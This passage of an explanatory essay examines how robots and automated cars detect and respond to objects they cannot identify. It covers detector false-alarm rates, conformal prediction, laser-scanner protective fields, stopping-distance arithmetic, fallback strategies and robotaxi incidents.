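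A robot could wait for several alarms in a row before reacting, though waiting uses up stopping distance. If errors in successive frames were independent, requiring three alarms would cut the false positive rate from 5% to 0.0125% and recall to 86%, and about two alarms in five would be correct. The real gain would be smaller because the errors are not independent, since a known lorry with an odd paint job will look odd in every frame.

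Better detectors help more. If OoDDINO's false positive rate of 0.06% held for whole objects on ordinary roads, about one alarm in seven would be correct. The rate may well not hold there, because it was measured on pixels in a small benchmark.

A robot can also ignore alarms that would not affect its route. Chen and colleagues argue that uncertainty about an object matters only if resolving it would change the plan, and identifying a strange object on a distant verge usually wouldn't. The number of false alarms a robot can tolerate also depends on what it does after each one.

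### What conformal prediction guarantees

None of these scores comes with a guarantee. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, provides one by replacing a single label with a set of possible labels. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the procedure:

1. Collect n labelled examples that the classifier did not train on, such as 500.
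2. For each example, compute 1 minus the probability the classifier gave to the correct label. A high result means a bad mistake.
3. Choose an acceptable error rate α, such as 10%. Sort the results from smallest to largest and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here that is the 451st. Call it q.
4. For each new object, keep every label with a probability of at least 1 − q.

The resulting set contains the correct label with a probability of at least 1 − α, which is 90% here. This holds even if the classifier is poor, although a poor classifier produces large, uninformative sets. The guarantee assumes that the new object comes from the same source as the 500 examples. Its result is then equally likely to fall at any position among the 501, so it has at least a 90% chance of being in the first 451.

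The guarantee therefore depends on the new object being drawn in the same way as the examples. Statisticians call this assumption exchangeability, which means that the probability of seeing the examples and the new object doesn't depend on their order. An unforeseen object may violate this assumption, because the examples may come from a place or season where such objects never appear.

A more basic problem is that the set can contain only labels the robot already has. Suppose q is 0.7, so the robot keeps labels with a probability of at least 0.3. The mattress's set then contains only "vehicle", which has a probability of 0.63, and a set with one label normally indicates confidence.

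*Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) shows how much this weakens the guarantee. If the next object has probability ν of belonging to a category absent from the data, the set contains the correct label with probability at least 1 − α − ν and at most 1 − ν. In one of the paper's examples, half of new objects belong to new categories, so a set meant to contain the correct label 90% of the time does so at most 50% of the time.

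On a road, ν would be tiny and the average would hardly change. But the guarantee covers only the average over all objects, so a robot could meet its 90% target while getting every unmodelled object wrong.

Xie and colleagues add a "joker" to the set, which stands for every category not yet seen. To decide when to include it, they build on Good and Turing's estimate that the chance of the next object belonging to a new category is roughly the number of categories seen exactly once, divided by the number of objects seen. If a fleet has logged 10,000 objects, and 20 of them are the only example of their category, the chance is about 0.2%. Adding the joker restores the guarantee, but the guarantee still depends on exchangeability. A robot that moves to a new city may meet new categories much more often than estimated from its logs.

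Engineers can use the same procedure to set an alarm threshold, for example so that at most 5% of familiar objects trigger an alarm. The procedure cannot limit the share of unforeseen objects that the robot misses, because nobody has a representative sample of those to calibrate on. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) applies conformal prediction to detecting failures in robot behaviour, and its guarantee likewise holds only when there is no shift between the calibration data and the robot's use.

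### Do larger models and open vocabularies solve the problem?

Open-vocabulary detectors replace the fixed label set with a list of names that the user supplies as text. Developers train them on huge collections of captioned images, so that a picture of a dog and the word "dog" produce similar lists of numbers, called embeddings. To classify an object, the detector computes the cosine similarity, (a · b) ÷ (|a| |b|), between the object's embedding a and the embedding b of each name, then picks the most similar name. A developer can add "mattress" to the list in seconds, without retraining the detector.

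Ilyas and colleagues found that Grounding DINO, an open-vocabulary detector, detected unusual objects much better than a detector trained only on ordinary street categories. Without extra training on unusual objects, Grounding DINO's average precision was 48% on RoadObstacle, 20% on RoadAnomaly and 26% on LostAndFound. The other detector scored 11%, 2% and 5%, even though any box around an unknown object counted as correct. Training Grounding DINO on the painted objects raised its scores to 54%, 29% and 29%.

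However, somebody still has to write the list of names, and Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models*, argue that this makes the models closed-set again, because they choose among the names supplied. They tested 13 models by showing each image twice, once with the full list and once with the correct names removed, so that every answer the second time was an error. They checked whether the models' confidence could separate correct answers from errors.

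Thresholds did a poor job of filtering out wrong answers. With a threshold that kept 95% of the correct answers, only 46% to 58% of the answers that passed were correct for the six image classifiers, and at best 22% for the seven object detectors. Simply adding more names to the list of categories led to more misclassifications.

Models have improved, though unevenly. *What Remains OOD?* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 37 models on images of 560 unusual concepts. A model counted as recognising a concept if the similarity between the image and the correct phrase passed a threshold. The best model recognised 80% of the full set and 60% of a harder subset. On the harder subset, the average rose from 23% for models released in 2021 to 52% for those from 2025, but most of that gain came by 2022.

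This test is only a rough guide to what a robot would miss on a road. Some of the concepts are fictional, and the researchers chose the harder images because an older model matched them poorly. The newest models tested are from 2025, and they match images to phrases instead of describing the images, so the strongest models of 2026 may do much better.

A longer list would not help with familiar objects in unfamiliar forms either. An overturned lorry belongs to a known category but may look nothing like the lorries in the training data. In *OODBench*, Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested ten vision-language models, which answer questions about images, on about 40,000 yes-or-no questions about common categories in unusual forms or surroundings. The models did markedly worse than on ordinary images.

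Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Surrogate Uncertainty for Black-box Visual Grounding* that a model's own confidence does not solve this either, because the same network that mistakes disinfectant for hairspray also computes the confidence. They instead looked up similar past cases and checked how often the model had been right. If there were few similar cases, they treated the answer as uncertain. On images from a robotics dataset, this raised one model's average precision from 44% to 67%. The method did no harm when the past cases came from a different kind of scene, but the gains were large only in familiar settings.

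A robot can also send an object it can't identify confidently to a larger model that is too slow to run all the time. In Chen and colleagues' system, the car's own detector flags such objects and a larger model running outside the car identifies them. The larger model recognised a bin and a vending machine that the car's detector could not identify. But Chen and colleagues had trained the larger model on all 49 types of object, including the 11 they left out of the detector's training. They did not test it on any object that neither model had been trained on.

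## Can a robot avoid an object without naming it?

Robots can avoid many objects without identifying them, and factory vehicles do so every day. Class-agnostic protection treats any occupied space as an obstacle, so the robot slows down or stops for a mattress just as it would for a person. The method can miss some objects because they barely register on the sensors, and it also stops the robot for things it could safely have driven through.

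### Protective fields

The most established device is the safety laser scanner, a sensor small enough to hold in one hand, which engineers mount low on a vehicle. SICK, a German manufacturer, describes how it works in *Operating instructions outdoorScan3 EtherNet/IP* (2023). A rotating mirror sweeps pulses of infrared light across a flat, fan-shaped area, and the scanner calculates the distance to an object from the time a pulse takes to return. An engineer marks out part of this area in advance as the protective field. If the scanner detects anything inside the field, it switches off a safety output, which signals the machine to stop.

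An engineer can also store several fields, so the vehicle uses a longer one at higher speeds. SICK's *Operating instructions microScan3 Safety laser scanner* (2016) describe adding a larger warning field, which sets off a light or sound before anyone reaches the protective field.

These scanners rarely break down in a dangerous way. SICK's *Operating instructions nanoScan3 Pro I/O* (2024) put the probability of a dangerous failure at 8 in 100 million per hour. That figure covers faults in the device but not objects that a working scanner cannot detect.

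### How much room a robot needs to stop

A protective field must be at least as long as the distance the robot needs to stop:

d = vt + v² ÷ 2a + m

Here v is the robot's speed, t its reaction time, a its deceleration and m a safety margin. The robot keeps moving at full speed during the reaction time. Braking then takes v ÷ a seconds at an average speed of v ÷ 2, which gives the second term.

A warehouse robot that travels at 1.5 m/s, reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 1.5 m/s² covers 0.45 metres before the brakes act and 0.75 metres while braking. It therefore needs 1.2 metres to stop, plus a safety margin.

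SICK's margin includes 65 mm for the scanner's measurement tolerance. A vehicle with little ground clearance needs up to another 150 mm, because the scanner detects a person's leg and the foot sticks out in front of it. These two allowances bring the warehouse robot's field to about 1.42 metres. SICK also allows for errors caused by reflective surfaces, which can add 350 mm, and for worn brakes. DGUV, the umbrella organisation for Germany's statutory accident insurers, warns that laser scanners measure very imprecisely at the edges of what they detect.

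The distance grows quickly with speed:

| Speed | Distance before braking | Braking distance | Total before margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m/s | 0.45 m | 0.75 m | 1.20 m |
| 3.0 m/s | 0.90 m | 3.00 m | 3.90 m |
| 6.0 m/s | 1.80 m | 12.00 m | 13.80 m |

Doubling a robot's speed quadruples its braking distance, because it takes twice as long to stop and its average speed while braking is twice as high.

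A robot's speed is therefore limited by how far away its sensor can reliably detect an obstacle, which depends on the obstacle's size. The nanoScan3's protective field reaches 3 metres for objects at least 70 mm across, such as a leg, but only 1.25 metres for objects of 20 to 30 mm. With a margin of 215 mm, the warehouse robot could travel at up to 2.5 m/s if it only had to stop for legs. To stop for a 30 mm post, it would have to stay below about 1.4 m/s, slightly slower than it actually travels.

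Cars need much more range. Braking as hard as its software allowed, the Tempe car needed about 29 metres to stop from 20 m/s, and a reaction time of 0.3 seconds would add another 6 metres. The nanoScan3's measurements are 0.17 degrees apart, or 9 mm at a distance of 3 metres. At 35 metres they would be about 10 cm apart, so a thin pole could fit between two of them.

### When the person is moving too

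The formula above counts only the robot's own movement. SICK says this assumes that a person in the robot's way will recognise the danger and stand still.

Speed and separation monitoring drops that assumption. It is one of the ways in which ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that work alongside people, allows a robot arm to share space with a worker. The arm must always be far enough away to stop before the two can touch. Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*, give a version of the formula that adds the distance a person could walk in the meantime:

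d = vt + v² ÷ 2a + w(t + v ÷ a) + m

A person walking towards the warehouse robot at a speed w of 1.6 m/s would cover 2.08 metres in the 1.3 seconds the robot takes to react and stop. The robot would then need 3.28 metres instead of 1.2, excluding the margin, which is more than the nanoScan3 can cover.

Bajrami and colleagues explain that a large detection field lets an arm move fast but causes more false stops, because people who are only passing by also trigger it. Fewer people trigger a small field, but the arm must then move slowly unless it can brake harder. The best size depends on how many people walk past, which engineers usually don't know when they set up the machine.

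Bajrami and colleagues put cameras in two working factory cells and recorded where people went over several shifts. In one cell, the recordings supported shortening the safety distance from 1.744 to 1.435 metres. Productivity rose by an average of 9% across the two cells. These results are encouraging, but they come from only two sites, and confidentiality agreements kept the researchers from publishing the full data.

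Robots can also lose less time by recalculating the required distance as the arm moves. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a system that surrounds each link of an arm with a sphere, which grows as the link speeds up and shrinks as it slows. The system updates the spheres ten times a second. Production took 11% longer than with no safety interventions, but less time than with a conventional method that set the arm's speed by distance.

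### Occupancy grids and unseen space

A protective field can trigger a stop, but a robot needs a map of the free space to steer around an obstacle. An occupancy grid divides the surroundings into small cells and stores the probability that each one is occupied. The software raises a cell's probability when a laser pulse reflects off something in it, and lowers it when a pulse passes through the cell and hits something further away.

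Suppose a cell starts with a 50% probability of being occupied, and a reflection is 7/3 times as likely if the cell is occupied as if it is empty. Each reflection multiplies the odds of occupancy by 7/3, so three reflections raise the probability to 93%. If each pulse that passes through multiplies the odds by 3/7, three such pulses lower the probability from 50% to 7%. The calculation assumes that errors are independent. Pulses that pass through a glass door are all wrong for the same reason, so their errors are not independent, and the calculated probability that the doorway is open rises with each pulse.

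No pulse reaches cells that lie behind other objects, so a cautious robot treats them as occupied. *Advanced vision and the future of robot safety in manufacturing* (Vu, 2020) describes this rule in a system sold by Veo Robotics, where Vu was chief technology officer. The system counts a space as empty only if its sensors detect something behind it. If they detect nothing in it or behind it, the space is "unknown", and the robot must keep away as if the space were occupied. In Vu's example, a worker's dark jeans may reflect too little infrared light for the sensors to detect the worker's legs, but the jeans still block the view of whatever is behind them.

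Veo's system also treats any object big enough to contain a person as a person, unless engineers have registered it as a workpiece. A worker in an unusual pose or costume gets the same protection as anyone else because the system, unlike most, doesn't have to recognise them as a person. This suits a factory cell, where engineers control what comes in and can register the exceptions.

Treating unseen space as occupied restricts a robot more when it moves around a building, since every corner and shelf hides some space. Suppose the warehouse robot is one metre from a corner, and someone might step out and walk straight towards it. Under the formula for a walking person, it would have to slow to about 0.35 m/s, even before adding a margin. If it assumed that anything hidden was stationary, it could keep its speed as long as its path stayed clear of the hidden space. The rule therefore also needs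 an assumption about how whatever is hidden might move.

Developers of automated cars also train neural networks to predict occupancy from camera images. Such a network can mark the space a mattress takes up as occupied without having a label for mattresses. Its output is class-agnostic, but it learned what occupied space looks like from examples and may miss an object unlike any of them. Some of these networks also estimate what is in hidden space. That helps with planning, but a confident guess that a hidden space is empty removes the protection that Veo's rule provides.

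### Pairing a learned detector with a simpler check

Class-agnostic systems stop for harmless objects and learned detectors miss unusual objects, so some engineers combine the two. Fraunhofer IKS's *PROTECT* describes a prototype from two German research institutes that uses cameras to control a robot arm's speed. The arm slows when a person enters one zone and stops when they enter a closer one. It keeps going at full speed when an automated vehicle drives past, whereas a simple protective field would make it slow down or stop.

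Telling people from vehicles requires a learned detector. The prototype pairs its detector with a motion check, which uses conventional image processing to find anything that moves. If the detector fails to recognise someone in a fire-protection suit, the motion check can still detect their movement.

A person detector needs help because it can miss people. In *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments*, Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues tested a detector on 2,520 images containing 7,532 people, and it missed 1,897 of them (25%). They deliberately included difficult cases, such as people hidden behind boxes they were carrying, so the miss rate would be lower in ordinary use.

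Their target was fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours. They calculated that checking nine images in a row would be enough, because 0.25 to the ninth power is about 4 in a million. They acknowledged that this calculation assumes independent errors. As with repeated alarms, that assumption is unrealistic, because someone the detector misses as they bend down to tie a shoe will look much the same in all nine images.

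The 4 in a million figure also can't be compared directly with the target, because it is the chance of missing a person in one set of nine images, while the target is a rate per hour. A system that checked one set every second, with somebody always present, would miss that person about once every 70 hours. A single miss might not injure anyone, but this rate is still far from the target.

Independence matters just as much between the detector and the motion check. The chance that both miss a person is the chance that the detector misses them, multiplied by the chance that the motion check misses someone the detector has missed. Suppose the detector misses 25% of people and the motion check misses 10%. If the errors are independent, both miss 2.5%. If the detector also misses everyone the motion check misses, both miss 10%, the same as with the motion check alone.

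PROTECT's two checks probably share some weaknesses. Both use the same cameras, so smoke or a blocked view could affect both. A collapsed worker's unusual pose is hard for the detector to recognize, and the motion check misses someone lying still. The prototype must also ignore motion from automated vehicles, so it might ignore a person walking close beside one. A laser scanner or pressure mat would share fewer of these weaknesses, since neither relies on cameras or movement.

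Fraunhofer IKS's *Safety Net* presents the camera system as an addition to conventional measures such as light barriers, which stop a machine when something interrupts a beam. This is a sensible way to introduce the cameras, but they cannot provide the extra speed that justified them if a light barrier still stops the arm whenever a vehicle drives through. To gain that speed, a factory would have to rely on the learned detector to decide when stopping is unnecessary.

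In *Monitoring RAS operation*, Wang, Wang and colleagues describe a system that uses a learned detector to find the worker and the robot. It discards any detection with a confidence below 80% and has no second check. This is risky because a person in a strange pose or outfit is more likely to produce a low-confidence detection. Wang and colleagues warn against using the system as a robot's only safety system.

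Bajrami and colleagues avoided the problem by keeping their learned software out of the safety system. It only recommends the size of the protective field, and a safety engineer reviews the recommendation before anyone changes the scanner's settings. If the software fails to detect a person, the recommendation may be worse, but the scanner will still stop the arm.

### What the sensors miss

Lasers and cameras can both miss glass. SICK warns that its scanner does not detect transparent objects. A clean glass door can also pass Veo's test for empty space, because the sensors may detect the room behind it.

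In *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs*, Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal (2025) studied a simulated robot that used camera images to drive through offices. They used language models to group its collisions by cause, and the causes included glass doors, thin protruding objects and featureless walls. Extra training in places with these hazards cut the failure rate from 46% to 18%, while the same amount of training in places chosen evenly cut it only to 34%.

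In one simulated run, a monitoring model recognised that a glass door resembled a known cause of collisions and handed control to a geometry-based planner, which avoided the door. In the real world, a planner that relied on lasers might have treated the doorway as open. A robot with such a planner may have to recognise glass before it can detect that the space is blocked.

Another limitation is that most safety scanners measure in a single flat plane. SICK suggests mounting the scanner about 150 mm above the floor, and no higher than 200 mm, so that it can detect someone lying down. At that height, the beams pass under a tabletop or a raised forklift blade, even if the robot is tall enough to hit it. They can also pass just over low objects, such as an empty standard European pallet, which is 144 mm high.

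Buerkle and Oboril explain in *Robots Meet Humans* that a robot's scanner has to sit high enough not to mistake a ramp for an obstacle, so it misses anything below that height. Their method at Intel Labs uses 3D distance sensors instead. It sorts the measured points into ground, structures high enough to drive under, and possible obstacles, then checks whether the robot can stop in time. It uses no AI, which they say makes it possible to certify for safety.

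A horizontal scanner cannot detect holes or drops. Its beams never touch the floor, so the space above a stairwell looks as clear as the space above solid ground. To avoid a drop, the robot needs a sensor that points downwards and a rule that treats missing floor as an obstacle. The ground-identification method that Buerkle and Oboril describe, from Intel Labs, could in principle support such a rule, although they discuss only ramps and objects.

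*Near-Field Perception for Safety Enhancement of Autonomous Mobile Robots in Manufacturing Environments* (Shih, Mei and colleagues, 2025) reports that lidar and ultrasonic sensors often fail to detect small objects near a robot's base. The researchers projected a line of laser light onto the floor and used a camera to look for breaks in it. This method detected every medium and large object they tried, including a shoe. It missed rubber bands and narrow zip ties in fewer than 5% of trials.

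Rain, fog and spray cause the opposite error, since a scanner can detect the droplets and stop the machine when nobody is nearby. SICK lists insects and leaves as further causes. It estimates that its outdoor scanner can keep a machine available about 99% of the time in strong rain, moderate snow or fog with 50 metres of visibility. The other 1% would be about 14 minutes in a full day of such weather. Smoke may be harder to handle, because it can trigger a stop while hiding a real obstacle. A recall by the robotaxi company Zoox has already involved smoke.

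Engineers can reduce these false stops by requiring the scanner to detect an object in several sweeps before it reacts. On the nanoScan3, going from two sweeps to four adds 60 milliseconds, during which the warehouse robot travels another 9 cm. They can also shrink the field. In heavy fog, SICK recommends a field no longer than 2 metres, which would limit the warehouse robot to about 2 m/s, or less once a margin is added.

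### Where geometry is not enough

Even a perfect map of occupied space wouldn't show which objects a robot needs to avoid. A sheet of plastic film and a metal bracket may take up the same space, but the robot can safely drive over only the film. Shih and colleagues drew up a table that sets a factory robot's response according to an object's size and category. For objects under 50 mm, the robot continues over nuts, bolts and paper but stops for clips and connectors, presumably to avoid crushing them.

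This brings classification errors back. The table lists small gloves twice, once among tools, where the robot continues, and once among safety equipment, where it stops or goes around. Someone might also be wearing the glove. The robot could stop for every glove, but then it would also stop for discarded ones.

A robot also cannot work out how much room to leave from an object's position alone. It can measure the object's speed without a label, but a pillar and a person waiting to cross an aisle both have a speed of zero. If the warehouse robot treated everything as a person who might walk towards it, it would need 3.28 metres of clearance from every shelf and could not use most aisles at 1.5 m/s. If it treated every stationary object as a pillar, it would leave too little room for the person. It also could not safely assume that no object moves faster than 1.6 m/s, because children and dogs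 can run faster than that.

One response is to use semantic safety margins, which vary the distance with the kind of object, but these require the robot to identify the object. A robot that can't do that could keep the smaller distance from things it has identified as fixed, such as shelves and pillars on its map, and the larger distance from everything else. That would keep the aisles usable, but the robot would pass closer to a person its software mistook for a pillar.

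## What should the robot do when it does not know what an object is?

A robot that cannot identify an object can plan for the worst way the object might move, keep further away, slow down, stop, back away, or ask a person for help. The stronger responses usually prevent more harm if the object is dangerous, but have greater drawbacks if it isn't. The right choice therefore depends on how likely the object is to be dangerous and how stopping would affect everyone nearby.

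### Fallbacks that keep the robot moving

The mildest fallback changes only how the robot predicts the object's motion. The Tempe software treated unknown objects as static. A more cautious robot assumes that an unknown object might move into its path, and checks that it could still avoid a collision. An object moving at speed v with maximum acceleration a could travel up to vt + ½at² in t seconds. A stationary object that can accelerate at 2 m/s² could move 1 metre in one second and 4 metres in two.

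This method doesn't need a label, but it needs a good measurement of the object's position and speed, and an assumed limit on how the object might move. If the limit is too high, the robot will be too cautious. A car braking at 7 m/s² from 20 m/s takes 2.9 seconds to stop, and something running at 5 m/s covers 14 metres in that time. A car programmed to allow for every unknown object dashing out at that speed would brake for things well back from the kerb. Designers therefore plan for the worst motion they judge plausible, but if they set the limit too low, a fast dog will exceed it.

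The robot can also leave a wider margin around the object. Chen and colleagues do this to allow for errors in an object's measured position. If the error has a standard deviation of 0.2 metres in each horizontal direction, their method adds about 0.45 metres on every side to cover the true position 95% of the time. It is harder to set a margin for uncertainty about what the object is, because there is no measurement error to calculate it from. A wide margin can also close off a narrow route, as in the warehouse aisles.

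Slowing down shortens the robot's stopping distance and gives its sensors more time to examine the object. Slowing unnecessarily also causes little delay, since driving at 15 m/s instead of 20 for five seconds adds only a little over a second to the trip. But the robot has to start slowing early, and the traffic behind has to react. If the robot learns nothing more about the object while slowing, it still has to decide what to do when it reaches it.

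### Testing wider margins indoors

In *CoSMO*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested margins that depend on what an object might be. A simulated robot had to find a series of objects in unfamiliar homes. The researchers gave five kinds of furniture and fittings a margin, from 0.2 metres for a television to 0.5 metres for a table, and gave 16 other categories none. Entering a margin counted as a collision and ended the run, even if the robot touched nothing.

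The robot began each run with an empty label set. As it moved, an "expert" told it the correct label and margin for whatever was nearby, sometimes after a delay. The robot compared each occupied cell of its map with the labels it had learned, kept every label that was similar enough, and applied the largest of their margins. A form of conformal prediction adjusted the similarity threshold to admit more labels after the robot had left out a correct one, and fewer otherwise. The aim was to include all the correct labels near the robot 90% of the time.

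The main comparison covered 2,195 runs:

| Method | Collisions | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid obstacles without using labels | 25.5% | 11.3% |
| Use the most likely label | 13.1% | 18.4% |
| Put the largest margin around every obstacle | 8.9% | 8.7% |
| CoSMO | 9.8% | 13.8% |

Treating every obstacle as the most hazardous kind gave the fewest collisions, but the margins blocked so many passages that the robot completed the fewest runs. CoSMO's caution also worked less well where space was tight. In an open home, it had 40% fewer collisions than the most-likely-label method and completed almost as many runs. In a more cramped home, it had 12% fewer collisions, and the share of completed runs fell from 24.5% to 20%.

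Sometimes an object resembled none of the labels the robot had learned. By default, CoSMO then added no extra margin, so the robot avoided the object itself but gave it no more room than a sofa. Wang and colleagues compared this default with two more cautious ones, including a worst-case margin of 0.5 metres, the largest for any category. They ran each setting 330 times:

| Extra margin for unmatched objects | Collisions with immediate labels | Collisions with labels delayed by 50 steps |
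|---|---|---|
| None (default) | 10.3% | 9.4% |
| 0.2 m | 12.1% | 9.4% |
| 0.5 m | 10.9% | 11.8% |

The collision rate ranged from 9.4% to 12.1%, and larger margins did not consistently lower it. This is only weak evidence against larger margins, because the best and worst settings differed by nine runs out of 330, which could easily be chance. The experiment also hardly tested the fallback, since no more than two collisions in any setting involved a category the robot had not yet learned. The hazards were common items such as tables and cabinets, which the expert soon labelled.

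CoSMO also has a mathematical guarantee that, over a long period, the robot should enter a margin at most about 10% of the time, plus allowances for delayed labels and correlated errors. The guarantee assumes that the robot detects every obstacle, the expert is right, and the robot has already learned the categories of the objects around it.

If the robot used the worst-case margin by default, the guarantee would also cover new objects that match no known label, as long as that margin is large enough for categories nobody has listed yet. It would still not cover new objects that resemble a known category. Suppose the robot has learned the category "cushion", which needs no margin. If a sleeping cat looks enough like a cushion, the robot will pass right beside it instead of using the default margin.

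A four-legged robot also ran CoSMO in two real indoor scenes. It completed 14 of 30 trials and entered a margin in five.

### Stopping and backing away

To stop, a robot needs enough room to brake and a safe place to stand still. A factory floor is usually safe, but a motorway lane is not, and some robots, such as drones in flight, cannot simply switch off their motors. A stopped robot also needs a rule for starting again. Waiting for the path to clear will probably work if a person is in the way, but a robot blocked by a mattress may be stuck until someone intervenes.

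Backing away can help a robot that has stopped in the wrong place. *Zoox Recalls Autonomous Taxis After One Drives Into Active Smoke and Fire* (Barmann, 2026) describes a robotaxi that drove into heavy smoke in June 2026. The smoke hid a fire scene that nobody had marked off with cones. The car braked hard while trying to steer away, then stopped in the middle of the scene. A Zoox employee sent it guidance, and it reversed out safely.

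To reverse safely, a robot has to know what is behind it, underneath it, or touching it. In 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco hit a woman, stopped, and then dragged her as it tried to pull over. A robot can reduce the risk by retracing the path it just took, but someone may have stepped onto that path since.

### Asking a person

A remote worker can often identify an object the robot cannot, and can understand a scene, such as a closed road, that identifying each object would not explain. But if the worker takes ten seconds to look at the video and answer, a car travelling at 20 m/s covers 200 metres in that time. The robot therefore usually has to slow down or stop before the worker answers, and the worker mainly helps it get going again.

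The robot also needs a working connection, an available remote worker, and software that will accept the worker's advice. Smith's *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* raises the possibility that a car's software will reject everything a remote worker recommends.

Chen and colleagues limit the number of requests by estimating how useful an answer would be. Their simulated car planned a route through several plausible versions of the scene and calculated how much better the route would be, on average, if the uncertainty were gone. It asked for help only if that improvement outweighed the burden of the request and the delay, and if the answer would arrive in time. Compared with asking at fixed intervals, this halved the number of unnecessary requests and raised the success rate by more than 6%. The car consulted a larger AI model, but the same test could apply to requests to a person.

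Nobody outside the companies knows how often robotaxis need this help. US Senator Edward J. Markey wrote to seven companies, including Waymo, Tesla and Zoox, about their remote workers (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). He told the federal regulator in a letter that the companies refused to disclose how often those workers intervene (Markey, 2026).

### When is a stop worth its cost?

Let p be the probability that carrying on would cause harm, M the cost of that harm (a miss), and F the cost of a false stop. Carrying on has an expected cost of pM. Stopping costs F if there was no danger, which has a probability of 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p)F. The robot should stop when

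pM > (1 − p)F, which is the same as p > F ÷ (F + M).

If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false stop, the robot should stop whenever the probability that carrying on is unsafe exceeds 1 ÷ 1,001, or about 0.1%. It should therefore stop even if it is 99.8% sure that carrying on is safe.

At that ratio, an alarm from even a poor detector can justify a stop. In the earlier example of a detector with a 5% false positive rate, about one alarm in 500 was correct, so an alarm meant a 0.2% chance of danger, which is above the threshold. For the weaker detector in the CARLA study, about one alarm in 1,800 was correct, or 0.06%, which is too low to justify a stop.

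These comparisons assume that the car would hit every dangerous object it ignored. But p is the chance of harm from carrying on, not the chance that an object is strange, so it is close to zero for an object far from the car's path. F isn't constant either. A detector that raised ten false alarms a second would keep the car from moving, and the whole journey would be lost.

The rule also assumes that a stop does nothing worse than waste time. Suppose that stopping carries an expected cost R of its own, for example from a rear-end crash, whether or not the object is dangerous. The robot should then stop only when p > (F + R) ÷ (F + M). With F = 1 and M = 1,000:

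| Chance that stopping causes harm as bad as a miss | R | Stop if the chance of danger exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 0.2% |
| 1 in 100 | 10 | 1.1% |
| 1 in 10 | 100 | 10.1% |

A 1% risk of a serious rear-end crash raises the threshold elevenfold. Late detection also raises it. If braking late would prevent only half the harm, the threshold doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%, even if braking adds no risk.

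The same arithmetic shows why slowing down is useful. Suppose that a false slowdown is a tenth as bad as a false stop, and that slowing prevents 80% of the harm. Slowing is then better than carrying on once the chance of danger exceeds about 0.01%, and stopping is better than slowing only above about 0.45%. When either detector raises an alarm, the chance of danger is between those two figures, so the car should slow down and keep looking.

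The formula's inputs are hard to determine. p is hard to estimate because there is no representative sample of unmodelled objects, and people will disagree about how many false stops are as bad as one death. A false stop also harms people outside the vehicle, so a company that counted only its passengers' lost time would set F too low.

### A ladder of fallbacks

Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, arrange several fallbacks in a fixed order. The robot's planner first proposes a set of possible actions. Fixed checks then reject any action that would cause a collision, exceed the robot's physical limits, or leave it unable to stop in time. If no action passes, the robot works through four steps until one succeeds:

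1. Stop, using a braking manoeuvre that engineers have verified in advance.
2. Reverse to the last position from which some action was acceptable.
3. Plan again, with more options and a shorter time horizon.
4. Ask a person to take control remotely.

Every robot follows the same steps, but the checks vary because robots differ in stopping distance, size and the slopes they can climb. A new kind of robot therefore needs its own checks and its own verified stop. The checks use a map of occupied space, so an object doesn't need a label to trigger the steps. However, Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that the sensors may miss transparent obstacles.

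Although the design is for many kinds of robot, the paper gives no results by robot type. Zhong and colleagues tested it on one set of simulated manipulation tasks, with 600 runs for each version:

| Version | Tasks completed | Collisions | Fallback rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 54% | 18% | 0% |
| Learned ranking of actions, no checks | 59% | 9% | 0% |
| Checks, no learned ranking | 55% | 4% | 11% |
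| Checks and learned ranking | 62% | 3% | 8% |
| Actions chosen at random | 31% | 7% | 12% |

The checks account for most of the drop in collisions. With the learned ranking added, the robot finished more tasks and used the fallbacks less, but the difference in collision rates, 4% versus 3%, is too small to mean much.

Zhong and colleagues argue that developers should report how often a robot uses its fallbacks as well as how often it collides, since a robot that never moved would have a perfect collision record. The random version supports their argument. Its actions still had to pass the checks, so it collided less often than the version with a learned ranking and no checks, but it completed barely half as many tasks. They also want developers to report how often a robot reaches each step of the ladder. They give only the total in their own results, so readers can't tell whether reversing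 or replanning ever solved the problem.

### What false stops cost on the road

Drivers have complained about false stops for years. In February 2022, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an investigation into about 416,000 Tesla cars after 354 complaints of unexpected braking while driver-assistance features were on. At the time, the agency knew of no resulting crashes or injuries. Complaints don't show how often such braking happens, because many drivers never report it. Uber suppressed emergency braking in the Tempe car because it feared similar false stops.

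A person at the wheel can override a false stop by pressing the accelerator, but a robotaxi has nobody to do that. Many robotaxis may also stop at once, and a stop that is reasonable for one faulty car can then be a serious hazard. On 31 March 2026, at least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped in the middle of roads in Wuhan, China, according to Reuters (2026). Caixin Global (2026) reported that a suspected system failure had triggered safety stops, that some passengers were stranded on an expressway, and that there were minor collisions but no injuries. Gioino (2026) reported that some passengers were trapped for up to two hours.

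The best-documented case is the San Francisco power cut of 20 December 2025, when a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of the city. It shows what can happen when a whole fleet relies on the same fallback, although a traffic light without power is a familiar object, not an unmodelled one. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker that it is safe to go, and wait for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in these requests created a backlog.

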